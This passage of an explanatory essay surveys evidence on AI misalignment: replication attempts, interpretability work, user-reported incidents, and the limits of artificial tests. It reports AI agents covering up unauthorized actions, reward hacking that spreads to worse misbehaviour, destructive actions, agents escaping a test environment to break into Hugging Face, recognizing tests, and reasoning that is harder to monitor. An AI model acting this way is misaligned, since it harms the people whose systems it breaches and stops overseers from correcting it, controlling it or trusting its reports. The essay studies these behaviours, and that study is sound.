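vigji repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published copies from before and after this stage of training, and did not find the effect that Apollo and OpenAI had reported. One attempt with one model can't overturn their result, but it suggests that the effect may depend on the model or on details of its training.

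A model that cared only about reward would have a stable goal that most people find pointless, as a paperclip maximizer does. Like AIXI, however, it would not value paperclips for their own sake.

Researchers also try to find out why a model misbehaved in a particular case. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, which describes Anthropic's work to understand what happens inside its models, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude and other AI systems have directed hacking attacks at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Explaining such behaviour often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation influenced the decision. The behaviour alone therefore doesn't show that a model has a stable wrong goal.

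According to InternetUA, Anthropic published research in August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. If the finding holds up, developers can't assume that a model will cheat only on the tasks where it learned to.

### Outside the test

An artificial test can show that a model is capable of some behaviour, but not how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. If researchers tell a model to achieve a goal at any cost and it then seeks power, it may only be following instructions. If they give it only two options, both bad, its choice is weak evidence of what it would do with more options. A model may also recognize a test and behave differently as a result.

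Reports from users avoid some of these problems but have others. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that people described in public posts. An AI model sorted them into overlapping categories. "Overeagerness" accounted for 43.4%, destructive actions for 17.2%, and reward hacking for 6.0%. About four-fifths caused no real damage or only recoverable losses, but 121 were severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a task that went well. The total number of tasks the systems performed is also unknown, so one can't calculate how often they misbehave.

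Some tests have had effects outside the laboratory. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses other incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during testing. Anthropic attributes these incidents partly to "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".

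These incidents are the clearest sign that present systems sometimes use harmful means to reach a limited goal, as we would expect from instrumental convergence. They don't show that the systems had any goal beyond the task. A paperclip maximizer would have broken in to make more paperclips and then looked for more resources.

Good behaviour can't rule out a hidden goal, because a machine planning a treacherous turn would also behave well at first. Reading a model's written reasoning may reveal such a plan, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team is therefore focusing more on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.
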